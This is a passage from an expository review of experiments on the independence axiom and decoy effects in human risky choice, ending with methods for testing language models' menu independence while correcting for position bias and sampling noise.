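Working out each person's preference separately avoids the problem of mixed groups. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich answer 18 problems 11 times each and recorded how long they took. On the 12 problems in the common-ratio and common-consequence pairs, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent on at least one problem.

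The response times helped because people answer faster when one option is clearly better for them. The researchers concluded that a student preferred L only if, for every length of time, she had chosen L at least as often as M within that time. When this condition holds, every model in a broad family that fits her answers and times implies that she prefers L, whatever the shape of its errors. The method was conclusive in 89% of cases and left the student's preference undetermined in the rest.

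One problem offered 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80% chance of 21 francs, and its partner divided both probabilities by four, to 25% and 20%. Across the three common-ratio pairs, 9% to 14% of the students with a verdict in both problems preferred the riskier option when the other was certain, and 52% to 65% preferred it in the mixed problem. The kind of noise in the calculation above cannot explain this increase. The common-consequence results were weaker. The share preferring the riskier option rose from about 35% to just over 50% in two pairs and did not rise in the third.

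The method produced a verdict more often when one option was certain (93%) than when neither was (86%). One would expect this if mixing shrinks the gap between the options but not the errors, although a sure amount may simply be easier to judge.

### Asking for amounts instead of choices

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues tried another way to deal with noise, asking people for the amounts that would make them indifferent between two options. A person might first state what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $25, and then what prize, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $25. Under expected utility the two amounts should be equal, while someone with Allais's preferences would name a larger amount in the second, mixed problem. Because the test compares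 amounts instead of counting choices, noise can't shrink a majority, and errors should cancel out if they are as likely to raise an amount as to lower it.

The researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 online participants. Individuals differed a great deal, and those whose amounts showed the pattern also tended to show it in ordinary choices.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the errors need not cancel. Take a person whose utility is the square root of the prize. An 80% chance of $25 gives her an expected utility of 4, the same as $16 for sure. Suppose she misjudges utility by 0.5, upwards or downwards with equal probability. In the unmixed problem she then names $20.25 or $12.25, which average $16.25. In the mixed problem she looks for a prize whose utility, multiplied by 0.25, equals 1. Misjudging that total by 0.5 changes the utility of the prize she names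 by 2, so she names $36 or $4, which average $20. The higher average makes her appear to have Allais's preferences, although she maximises expected utility.

In this example the bias makes the effect more likely to be found, so it would not explain why the 2024 experiment found none. Larger errors in the unmixed problem would make the effect less likely to be found, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that with suitable errors the two averages can take any positive values. Counting how often one amount exceeds the other avoids this problem with averages, but the count can also be misleading, for example if a person's two errors are related.

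The prizes and probabilities may matter more than the choice of test. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their majority test to the choices of the same 900 people, 10% of the problem pairs showed the common-ratio effect and 10% showed its reverse. The 2024 experiment covered a wide range of prizes and probabilities, whereas earlier researchers had concentrated on problems where the two options had similar expected values. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person who follows prospect theory would choose in 3,645 pairs of problems. That person would reverse in Allais's direction in only 383 pairs, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. An experimenter can therefore find few reversals among people who violate the axiom, because one option is too attractive in both problems.

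### What happens away from the classic problems

McGranaghan's team went on to map where the effects appear. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, recruited 2,102 people online and built sets of three linked problems, such as this one:

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Lottery mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | $27 for sure | 90% chance of $35 | none |
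| Mixed with the sure prize | $27 for sure | 9% chance of $35, 90% chance of $27 | $27, with 90% probability |
| Mixed with nothing | 10% chance of $27 | 9% chance of $35 | $0, with 90% probability |

The unmixed problem and the one mixed with $0 form a common-ratio pair. The two mixed problems, one with a sure $27 and one with $0, form a common-consequence pair. A common-ratio effect is therefore the sum of the effects of mixing in a sure $27 and then replacing that $27 with $0.

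The researchers tested 20 combinations of the gamble's chance of winning and the weight on the third lottery. They again asked for amounts, and ordinary choices led to the same conclusions about average behaviour. They found both of Allais's effects in problems close to the classic ones. In other problems, people often took more risk when the sure prize was mixed in, and less when a payoff of nothing replaced it. These changes partly cancelled, so the common-ratio effect was modest, while the *reverse* common-consequence effect was strong. The common-ratio effect grew with the weight on the third lottery and disappeared at the lowest weight.

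This gives some support to the safety-net argument in *On The Independence Axiom*, which had seemed to predict the reverse of people's usual choices in Allais's own problem. In other problems, people often take more risk when the shared outcome is a good prize. The researchers suggest that people trade off the total chance of winning something against the value of what they might win. Mixing a sure $27 into the gamble raises the chance of winning something from 90% to 99%, while keeping some chance of $35. Neither expected utility nor the leading alternatives, including prospect theory, predict the combination of effects they found.

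Responses also varied more than the averages show. Each of the three comparisons can show an effect, its reverse or no effect, which makes 27 possible patterns. The most common pattern accounted for only 15% of observations. The researchers estimate that about half of the variation in people's stated amounts reflects real differences in preference.

Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, found that most violations were the opposite of Allais's pattern. They compared a sure $20 with 45 lotteries spread evenly over the possible combinations of $10, $20 and $30, and then mixed a sure $10 into both options. Many of the lotteries had an average payoff above $20, so people often preferred the lottery before the mixing. Across 118 students, 25% of paired choices violated the axiom. Students switched 15% of the time after choosing the sure $20 and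 39% of the time after choosing the lottery.

Those two rates exaggerate the difference in preferences. The noisy chooser described earlier also switches more after a risky choice (62% of the time) than after a safe one (38%), because her risky choices are mostly errors. Jain and Nielsen allowed for this by comparing problems in which equally large majorities had favoured the lottery or the sure amount, and found that switches towards safety were still more common. This only partly corrects for errors, because the size of a majority is only a rough guide to how strongly each person prefers an option.

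The pattern did not depend on the particular lottery mixed in. Results were similar when another 147 students saw the options mixed with equal chances of each of the three prizes. The pattern did not depend on complete certainty either, since the difference remained when the researchers replaced the sure $20 with a lottery that paid $20 nine times out of ten.

### Why paying for one random answer assumes independence

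Experimenters who use real money usually pick one question at random at the end of a session and play out the lottery the person chose, so the session itself is a mixture of all the lotteries that person chose.

Suppose an experimenter asks Kahneman and Tversky's unmixed problem as one of four questions and picks one question at random to pay out. Choosing the sure $3,000 then gives the participant a 25% chance of $3,000 from that question, and choosing the gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000. Her answers to the other three questions act as the third lottery. If she treats the whole session as one lottery, she has not really been offered a sure $3,000, and her answer can't be used to predict what she would choose if she were.

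Her answer is a guide only if she ranks the two options the same way with and without the rest of the session mixed in. The economist Uzi Segal called the condition this requires *compound independence*. It means that replacing one of the lotteries inside a two-stage lottery with a better one makes the whole better. Mixture independence goes further because it applies after the two stages have been merged into a single list of probabilities. Segal showed that anyone who satisfies compound independence and sees no difference between a two-stage lottery and its merged version must also satisfy mixture independence.

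An experimenter who pays this way and still reports violations of mixture independence therefore has to assume that people keep the stages separate. Jain and Nielsen state this assumption and cite evidence that compound independence holds when each question appears on its own screen, as in their experiment. They also cite earlier studies in which the payment method made no difference to the rate of violations. Kahneman and Tversky avoided the problem by not paying for the choices, but then had to trust people to say what they would do with real money.

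### Whether people stand by their violations

A person who violates the axiom may have made a mistake that she would like to correct, or she may reject the axiom. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between lotteries, and then could revise either the choices or the rules if they conflicted. The rules covered six axioms: mixture independence, independence of irrelevant alternatives, transitivity, stochastic dominance, branch independence and consistency. Between 82% and 90% of participants endorsed each axiom. Nearly four times as many people changed their choices to fit an axiom as gave up the axiom.

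Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. It had listed them beside rules that were nonsensical or prescribed the opposite, which may have made the axioms look better. It also let only people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it revise. Herweg and colleagues dropped those rules, described each axiom as a "choice assistant" that could choose on the person's behalf, and let all participants reconsider all their decisions.

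They tested four axioms, and general mixture independence was not one of them. One was transitivity, and the other three were:

- **Stochastic dominance:** prefer a lottery that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some amount.

- **Consistency:** treat two lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities alike, even if different random numbers produce the prizes.
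- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries share a prize with the same probability, changing that prize in both must not change your preference.

Common-consequence pairs test branch independence, which is one part of mixture independence. In one pair, the first problem offered a choice between €15 for sure and a gamble with a 30% chance of €24, a 50% chance of €15 and a 20% chance of nothing. The second problem replaced the 50% chance of €15 shared by both options with a 50% chance of nothing, which left a choice between a 50% chance of €15 and a 30% chance of €24.

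Only 40% of the 237 participants wanted the assistant to apply branch independence for them, compared with 83% for dominance. The share who violated branch independence at least once was also 40%, though the two groups may overlap. About 24% of all participants kept violating it after reviewing their choices and still declined the assistant, which the researchers count as an intentional violation. About 3% corrected their choices and accepted the assistant, which the researchers count as a mistake. Across all four axioms, roughly 70% of the cases counted as either intentional violations or mistakes were intentional.

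Some of those violations may have been less deliberate than the label suggests. People could decline the assistant and still follow the axiom themselves, so declining did not necessarily mean they disagreed with the axiom. In 90% of cases people kept their original decision about the assistant, which could reflect conviction or fatigue. But most people were willing to let the assistant choose when the axiom was dominance, so a general dislike of assistants cannot fully explain why so few did for branch independence.

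When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had endorsed branch independence at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share of the clear cases fell from 91% to 63%. The share was 87% in another version they ran with 112 more people, which used Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer lottery display, so the display does not seem to explain the disagreement.

Results in other studies have also depended on how researchers put the question. Steven Humphrey and Nadine-Yasmin Kruse gave people arguments about their own particular choices, and many kept the choices that violated Savage's version of the axiom. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues showed people the same choice in stages and as a single list of probabilities. On average, people who chose differently in the two versions revised their answers to agree with independence.

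*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that a person would do better to change. One tests for specific misunderstandings, another uses people's stated confidence, and the third tests whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is plainly a mistake. The three methods identified different choices.

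## Human experiments that add a third option to the list

Researchers usually test menu independence in people by adding either a decoy or an extreme option. A decoy tends to draw people towards the option that dominates it, which is called the attraction effect. An extreme option tends to draw people towards whichever original option it leaves in the middle, which is called the compromise effect.

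Both effects are easy to picture with single-prize gambles, which have only two attributes, the probability of winning and the prize. Let L be an 83% chance of $12 and M a 67% chance of $15. Both have an expected value of about $10. The psychologist Douglas Wedell used this pair in 1991, along with the two decoys at the top of the table. The other three lotteries in the table are invented examples.

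| Lottery added to L and M | Where it lies | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 78% chance of $10 | Worse than L on both attributes, but likelier to pay than M | More people choose L |
| 62% chance of $13 | Worse than M on both attributes, but with a larger prize than L | More people choose M |
| 67% chance of $12 | Same prize as L but less likely, same probability as M but a smaller prize | Little or none |
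| $10 for sure | Likelier than both, with a smaller prize, so L is in the middle | More people choose L |
| 50% chance of $20 | Less likely than both, with a larger prize, so M is in the middle | More people choose M |

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) first reported the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. According to *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016), 93 people answered the same questions about cars, restaurants, beers and other products twice, two weeks apart, with a decoy included only once. Across the products, the decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by nine percentage points. Such an increase violates both regularity and the ratio condition.

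A compromise effect can occur without violating regularity. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson in which people chose about equally often between a cheap, basic camera and a mid-priced one. When the menu also had an expensive camera, about half chose the mid-priced one and a quarter chose each of the others. The mid-priced camera's share did not rise, so regularity held, but its odds against the cheap camera went from 1:1 to 2:1. The expensive camera drew its share from the camera it resembled least, whereas the added bus in Debreu's example takes passengers from the bus it resembles.

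### Decoys among gambles

Howes and colleagues describe experiments in which Wedell always showed people three gambles at a time. Each person saw L and M twice, once with L's decoy and once with M's. A person made a reversal if they chose L when L's decoy was present and M when M's decoy was present.

About 20% of the pairs of choices were reversals. That rate alone doesn't show an effect, because someone who chose between L and M by tossing a coin would make reversals in 25% of pairs. They would make inverse reversals, choosing M beside L's decoy and L beside M's, just as often. Wedell therefore compared the two rates. Reversals were significantly more common than inverse reversals for all three decoy positions in which only one gamble dominated the decoy, but not when both gambles dominated it. Adding a third gamble is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

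Most of the early studies asked about hypothetical choices. Herne (1999), in *The Effects of Decoy Gambles on Individual Choice*, paid people according to the gambles they chose and still found decoy effects. Her gambles all had the same expected value, about £3.30. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2019) reports that the attraction effect in Herne's first experiment, measured as the rate of reversals minus the rate of inverse reversals, averaged 24 percentage points and ranged from 16 to 35 depending on the gambles.

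Comparing this result with Huber's nine points requires an adjustment for the difference in design. Suppose that nobody chooses a decoy, that L's decoy raises L's share by a, and that M's decoy raises M's share by b. Compared with the plain pair, L's share is a higher on one menu and b lower on the other, so swapping the decoys moves it by a + b. Reversals minus inverse reversals also equals a + b, because people who choose the same gamble both times don't change L's share. Herne's 24 points therefore correspond to an average of about 12 points per decoy.

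Castillo measured both the swap and the effect of adding a single decoy. He gave 207 people 28 choices each and paid them based on one. A typical pair was an 80% chance of £7 and a 55% chance of £12.50, with decoys of a 75% chance of £6 and a 50% chance of £11.50. The riskier gamble always had an expected value about 20% higher, to allow for people's dislike of risk. Participants chose a decoy or another added gamble in only 10 of 5,794 choices.

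With these standard decoys, reversals exceeded inverse reversals by about 7 points, less than a third of Herne's figure. Castillo also compared different people who saw the same pair of lotteries with different third options. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Type of decoy | Safer gamble's share when its decoy is added | Riskier gamble's share when its decoy is added | Effect of swapping the decoys |
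|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +5.3 | +1.0 | +6.8 |
| Distant, dominated by one gamble | +7.7 | −3.1 | +4.6 |
| Distant, dominated by both gambles | +0.7 | −4.5 | −3.8 |

The first two columns add up to the third almost exactly, as the calculation above predicts. They also show that nearly all of the attraction effect came from the safer gamble. The 5.3-point increase was mostly due to one pair of gambles. An experiment that only swaps decoys would not reveal either fact.

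Castillo designed the distant decoys to separate two explanations. The first is that a decoy changes how much weight people give to each attribute. L's decoy has a small prize, which widens the range of prizes on the menu and makes the gap between L's prize and M's look less important. A decoy with a much smaller prize should then have a larger effect, but Castillo found no clear increase. The second explanation is that people who are torn between two gambles take dominance over the decoy as a reason to choose one of them. The effect should then vanish if both gambles dominate the decoy.

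Instead it turned slightly negative. In one case, people chose between a 75% chance of £7.50 and a 55% chance of £12.50, and the added gamble was a 35% chance of £7.50. Additions like this pushed some people towards the safer gamble, although their probabilities were closer to that of the riskier one. Castillo concludes that people give *more* weight to an attribute when its range grows, so adding a very low probability to the menu makes probability matter more. The evidence for this is modest, and the negative figures in the table are only weakly significant. When the same people saw both menus, the effect was −9 points in one order and +1 in the other. Participants also became more cautious as the session went on, which would explain this gap. The average of the two effects is −4, close to the figure in the table.

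These averages combine people who behaved very differently. Castillo classified 100 of the 207 participants as consistent, including 46 who always chose the same gamble from a pair whatever third option he added. The choices of another 68 fitted the explanation based on dominance.

Mohr, Heekeren and Rieskamp (2017), in *Attraction Effect in Risky Choice Can Be Explained by Subjective Distance*, studied 18 people in a brain scanner. They worked out which gambles each person liked about equally, such as an 80% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $80. Each person then made 72 choices from pairs like this, 72 with a decoy for the safer gamble added to the pair, and 72 with a third gamble added that both others dominated. The decoy had the same prize as the safer gamble, but its probability was 10 percentage points lower.

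On average, people chose the safer gamble 5.7 percentage points more often with the decoy than in the other two conditions. Adding the gamble that both others dominated made no significant difference. Because the researchers had matched the gambles closely, a change of this size could change which one a person chose more often.

A decoy can also influence a choice after it is removed. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, showed people three gambles for eight seconds, removed one, and gave them two seconds to choose between the others. Two of the gambles were a 70% chance of $20 and a 30% chance of a larger prize, which the researchers had adjusted until the person liked the two gambles about equally. The third gamble was the decoy, and it disappeared on two thirds of the trials. People did not know in advance which gamble would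 disappear, so they had to compare all three.

As in the other experiments, people chose the gamble that dominated the decoy more often. Because nobody could choose the decoys, the researchers could also use ones that were *better* than one of the original gambles. These decoys lowered the share of the gamble they dominated. Experiments by Jonathan Pettibone and Wedell conflict with this last result, and Howes and colleagues discuss the conflict but do not resolve it.

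Soltani and colleagues compared each decoy with the average over all decoys, not with a menu that had never contained one, so their results show that the third gamble mattered but do not test regularity. They also found strong effects from distant decoys and none from close ones. This is hard to reconcile with Castillo, whose distant decoys had no more effect than his close ones, and with Mohr and colleagues, who got their effect from a 10-point difference in probability.

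### Numbers, pictures and failed replications

By 2014 the attraction effect was a standard finding in marketing research, but nearly all of the evidence came from experiments that described the options in tables of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested whether the effect still occurred when people could see or taste the options. In two of their experiments, with 507 and 791 people, some participants saw the probability of each gamble as a number and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. The decoy was slightly worse than the riskier gamble, and the table shows how many people chose the riskier gamble.

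| Gambles | Probability shown as | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% chance of $197 or 28% chance of $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| Same | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 73% chance of $12 or 28% chance of $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Same | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

When the gambles were shown as numbers, the decoy doubled or nearly doubled the riskier gamble's share. That is a large failure of regularity but not a preference reversal, because most people still chose the safer gamble. When the gambles were shown as wheels, the decoy had almost no effect. Oddly, three of the four shares for each pair are nearly the same, and only the share for numbers without a decoy is much lower. The wheels may have made the riskier gamble more attractive even without the decoy, which would leave less room for the decoy to raise its share.

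Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. They found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that described every attribute with numbers alone, and in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers. In another 27 studies, people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or read a verbal description of it. None of these produced a significant attraction effect, and one produced a significant change in the opposite direction, which the researchers call a repulsion effect. When they added a watery grape drink to a choice between normal cherry and normal grape, the share choosing normal grape similarly fell, from 53% to 39%, though this was just short of significance.

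*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports similar findings. Only 11 of its 91 attempts to produce the effect, across 23 kinds of product, gave reliable results. Verbal and pictorial descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that several conditions can suppress the effect: people may already strongly prefer one of the original options, fail to notice that one of them dominates the decoy, differ in which attribute they care about, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. Studies that ignore these conditions should be expected to give mixed results. Valkanova and Yordanov, who found decoy effects in two language models, accept this reading of the human evidence in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024).

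The reply explains some of the failures better than others. It is hard to see on a wheel that 28% is more than 23%, so people may have missed the dominance in the first pair of gambles. The dominance should have been easier to notice in the second pair, where the decoy had the same 28% chance as the riskier gamble but a prize of $30 instead of $33. A strong existing preference does not always prevent the effect, since the decoy doubled the share of a gamble that only 14% had chosen. The more conditions the effect needs, the less relevant it is to ordinary choices, where people may like one option much better than the others.

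Howes and colleagues offer a reason why presenting gambles as numbers might strengthen the effect. Few people can multiply 0.83 by 12 accurately in their heads, but anyone can see that $12 is more than $10 and 83% is more than 78%. They model a chooser who estimates expected values with some error and can also see which numbers are larger. A gamble that beats another on both attributes is more likely to be a good one, so this chooser does well to favour it, and Howes and colleagues do not count the resulting reversals as irrational. The chooser makes no reversals when the estimates are exact, more as they get noisier, and fewer as the chooser gets worse at telling which number is larger. If wheels make that comparison harder, they should weaken the effect.

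One result doesn't fit so well. In a third experiment, Frederick and colleagues asked some participants to estimate the probabilities on the wheels as numbers before choosing, and the decoy still had no effect.

Later work found more exceptions. Spektor and colleagues found in 2018 and 2022 that the effect could reverse when they arranged visual options in a triangle. *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* argues that the contrast between numbers and pictures is superficial, though it still describes the effect as robust with numbers. Howes and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect shrank under time pressure, with fuller descriptions of the attributes, or with a larger difference in expected value between the original options. That difference in expected value may be one reason Castillo's effect was smaller than Herne's.

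Numerical descriptions favour the attraction effect but don't guarantee a large one. Language models usually get lotteries as numbers, so experiments with numerical gambles are the closest human comparison. In those experiments, a single decoy has changed choice shares by between almost zero and 16 percentage points.

### Putting the choice inside a longer list

Experimenters often ask for many choices at once. In a choice list, each line is a separate choice between two options, and one option gets steadily worse from line to line. The line where a person switches shows roughly how much risk she will accept.

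Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, tested whether people answer a question in a list as they would answer it alone. They recruited 571 online workers. Some chose between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4, either alone or with one other question on a separate screen. Others saw the same choice as line 11 of a 26-line list, in which the chance of winning $4 fell from 100% to 50% while the $3 stayed the same. Outside the list, 23% took the gamble, compared with 45% inside it.

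The researchers repeated the comparison with a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4, so that neither option was certain. Participants chose the riskier option 30% of the time outside the list and 38% of the time inside it, which was not a significant difference.

The extra lines in a list matter because a person answers every line and the experimenter pays for one at random. Her choices on the other 25 lines therefore act as a third lottery mixed into both options on line 11. If she satisfies mixture independence, she should answer line 11 as if it stood alone. The extra lines are not decoys, because a decoy is something she could choose instead of L or M, and each line in the list still has only two options.

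Freeman and colleagues explain their result with the example of a person who has Allais's preferences. She prefers $3 for sure to an 80% chance of $4, but prefers a 90% chance of $4 to the $3. Suppose a list has just these two choices. If she picks the 90% chance on one line, she has at least a 5% chance of leaving with nothing, whatever she picks on the other. The $3 no longer gives her certainty, so she has less reason to prefer it. In the second comparison neither option was certain to begin with, which would explain the smaller change. But the 8-point increase there, though not statistically significant, is only weak evidence that the list had no effect, and the list may also have changed how people compared the options.

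The two kinds of test can overlap. James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Ulrich Schmidt put a dominated option in a separate question instead of on the same menu, and paid people for one randomly chosen question. The dominated option still changed people's choices in the original question. Random payment alone cannot easily explain a change in a predictable direction, so people may also carry comparisons over from one question to another.

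The list changed what Freeman and colleagues would have concluded about mixture independence. Outside the list, the riskier option was slightly more popular when neither option was certain than when one was (30% against 23%). This difference was in the direction of the common-ratio effect but was not significant. Inside the list, the riskier option was slightly less popular when neither option was certain (38% against 45%). Among people who completed both lists and switched only once in each, 33% showed the common-ratio pattern, 45% showed its reverse and 22% switched on the same line in both. Freeman and colleagues recommend that anyone using a choice list also give one of its lines to a separate group as a single question, to check whether the list changes the answer.

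## How to run the test on a language model

In some ways a language model is an easier subject than a person. A researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times, using a fresh session each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The researcher also doesn't have to pay out on one randomly chosen answer and assume that the subject treats each question separately. But a model's answer can depend heavily on which option comes first, and its training text probably included the famous problems along with the answers people gave.

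This procedure tests menu independence:

1. Find two lotteries, L and M, that the model chooses about equally often.
2. Ask about them in both orders, using a fresh session each time.
3. Add a third lottery, N, and ask in all six orders.
4. Replace N with control lotteries and ask again.
5. For each question, read the probabilities of the answer tokens or sample many answers.
6. Repeat each question unchanged, to see how often the answer changes for no reason.
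7. Vary the wording, the stated objective and thinking mode.

A test of mixture independence follows the same steps, except that the second question offers the two mixtures and so needs only two orders. Mixing also makes the question longer, so a suitable control lengthens it without mixing in a third lottery, for example by splitting L's 40% chance of nothing into two 20% chances.

### Choosing the lotteries

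The log-odds of L against M are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities. Suppose adding N lowers the log-odds by 0.5. A model that chose L over M 60% of the time would then do so 48% of the time, so it would now choose M more often than L. If it had chosen L 95% of the time, the share would fall only to 92%, which is hard to detect. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments. They recommend starting with a broad set of pairs, then using most of the repeats on those where the model chooses each option about equally often.

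To find a close pair, a researcher can keep L fixed and raise M's prize in small steps. This may not work in thinking mode, where Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. Making the expected values equal doesn't help either, since two OpenAI models in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) took the risk-free option every time they had to choose among options with equal expected values. With such models, a researcher can instead measure the prize at which the model switches to M and check whether adding N changes that prize.

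The researcher should collect new answers for the baseline instead of reusing the ones that picked the pairs. Some pairs look close only by chance, and their shares will move away from an even split when the researcher asks again, with or without N. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, avoided this problem by picking their close cases in a separate run. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Even with this precaution, reversals will be more common among close pairs than in ordinary questions.

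Control lotteries help separate the effect of N from the effect of a longer menu. Let L again be a 60% chance of $50 and M a 30% chance of $110.

| Added lottery | Relation to L and M | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $20 | Decoy for L | Whether the model moves towards L |
| 25% chance of $100 | Decoy for M | Whether the model moves towards M |
| 25% chance of $40 | Dominated by both | Whether any third option shifts the odds |
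| 30% chance of $110 | Copy of M | Whether the copies split M's share |

If the first three lotteries all shift the odds by the same amount in the same direction, the length of the menu is the likely cause. If the two decoys shift the odds in opposite directions, their content affects the choice.

Some researchers also let the model answer "indifferent" or "tie". This option adds an item to the menu, so it should appear in every version of the question or in none. It is also a poor measure of indifference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked four models to compare pairs of texts that followed their instructions equally well. The models chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they gave the two texts identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when rating them separately.

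### A fresh session or the same conversation

Buchanan and Foster sent each question in an isolated session. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, likewise gave Llama models gambles one at a time, with no memory of earlier trials. Isolated sessions are the better default because the two menus then differ only in the added option.

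If the second question follows the first in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the prompt. The model may repeat that answer to stay consistent, or change it because being asked again suggests it was wrong. Either behavior could hide or imitate a menu effect, so this version of the test needs its own baseline, a conversation in which the second question is identical to the first. It is still the right test of what happens when a user mentions another option halfway through a chat. It also lets the experimenter run the check for learning described earlier, by withdrawing the extra option.

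### Position bias and how to correct it

The simplest test for position bias offers the same option under both labels. Buchanan and Foster did this with identical investments, and ten of their twelve models gave one label more than 85% of the probability on average. When the investments differed, position had more effect the closer the choice was. In the seven open-weight models, whose token probabilities the researchers could read directly, position never decided the choice when one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. These models favoured the same slot in both orders in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally good. Pairs near indifference, which are the most informative, are therefore also the most exposed to position bias.

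The bias has no standard size that a researcher could subtract. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), listing a product first of three lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the texts for 908 pairs. The model chose the second text in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and the first text in both orders for one. The bias can also change with the question. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev leaned towards the second statement in one study and hardly at all in another.

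Asking in both orders makes it possible to remove the bias. Suppose the model's preference for L over M is worth d on the log-odds scale, and being listed first is worth b. With L first, the log-odds of the first option against the second are g₁ = d + b. With M first, they are g₂ = −d + b. The preference is half the difference,

d = ½(g₁ − g₂),

and the position bias is half the sum.

Suppose a model chooses the first option 98.2% of the time when L is first and 88.1% of the time when M is first. The log-odds are 4 and 2, so d is 1 and b is 3. Without position bias, the model would choose L 73% of the time.

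Averaging the two probabilities of choosing L instead, 98.2% and 11.9%, gives 55%, which makes the preference look much weaker. *DIAL* (2026), which proposes a way to correct language models used as judges, explains that such an average mixes preference and position bias in a non-linear way. In a menu test, this can create a false result. If adding N cut the position bias from 3 to 1 and left the preference unchanged, the average would rise from 55% to 69%, while the corrected figure would stay at 73%. The average is still useful for estimating how often the model will choose L if the order is random.

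The correction assumes that the first-position effect is the same size in both orders. Two measurements are enough to determine two unknowns, but not to check that assumption as well. The effect does vary between pairs. Buchanan and Foster estimated it for Qwen3-8B at +0.30 on one set of investments and −0.97 on another, so an estimate from some pairs should not be used to correct others.

With three options, the researcher averages the log-odds of L against M over all six orders. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves that rotating the list so that every option takes every position once is enough to cancel the bias, provided the bias depends only on position. But in the three rotations L-M-N, M-N-L and N-L-M, L comes before M twice and after it once. The other three orders reverse this imbalance, so the procedure uses all six.

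A model can favor an option because of its label as well as its position. If the first option is always called "A", swapping the lotteries corrects for both effects but does not show which one mattered. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes how to separate them by swapping the labels and reversing the order independently, which gives four versions of each pair.

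### How often identical questions get different answers

Suppose a model chooses L 60% of the time and M 40% of the time. If a researcher asks the same question twice, the chance that the answers differ is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%.

A researcher who asked once with N on the menu and once without it could therefore see the answer change in nearly half of such pairs even if N had no effect. The baseline for judging any such result is how often two answers to the same question differ. This rate falls to 18% for a model that chooses one lottery 90% of the time and to 2% for one that chooses it 99% of the time, so the researcher has to measure it with the same lotteries and the same model as the test.

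The baseline also depends on what the researcher records. *JEV versus LLMs* compared reported probabilities instead of single sampled answers, so the option with the higher probability was the same in 98.6% of 493 identical repeats. At temperature 0 the baseline should be zero, but a trivial change in wording can still reverse a 51% preference.

For measured probabilities, Rajput and colleagues subtract the noise directly. They ask about every menu twice. If s is the change in log-odds when N is added, and r₂ and r₃ are the differences between the repeats of the two-option and three-option menus, they calculate

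s² − ½(r₂² + r₃²).

The half is needed because each difference between repeats contains the noise of two runs on one menu, whereas s contains the noise of one run on each menu. If the noise is independent from run to run, the average of this quantity over many questions is the average squared effect of N. Without the subtraction, noise alone would produce a positive result, since squares can't be negative.

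### How many answers a test needs

If a researcher can read an open-weight model's token probabilities, one run gives the exact choice probabilities for that prompt. The researcher should add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space, and report how much probability falls on other tokens. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that named neither option.

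For models that don't provide these probabilities, Buchanan and Foster sampled 20 to 50 answers per menu. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) sampled 10 in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that sampling 50 made little difference to their conclusions, which were about averages over many prompts. But for one pair of lotteries near indifference, the standard error of the share of answers choosing one lottery is 16 percentage points with 10 answers and 7 with 50. Both are too large to detect most menu effects.

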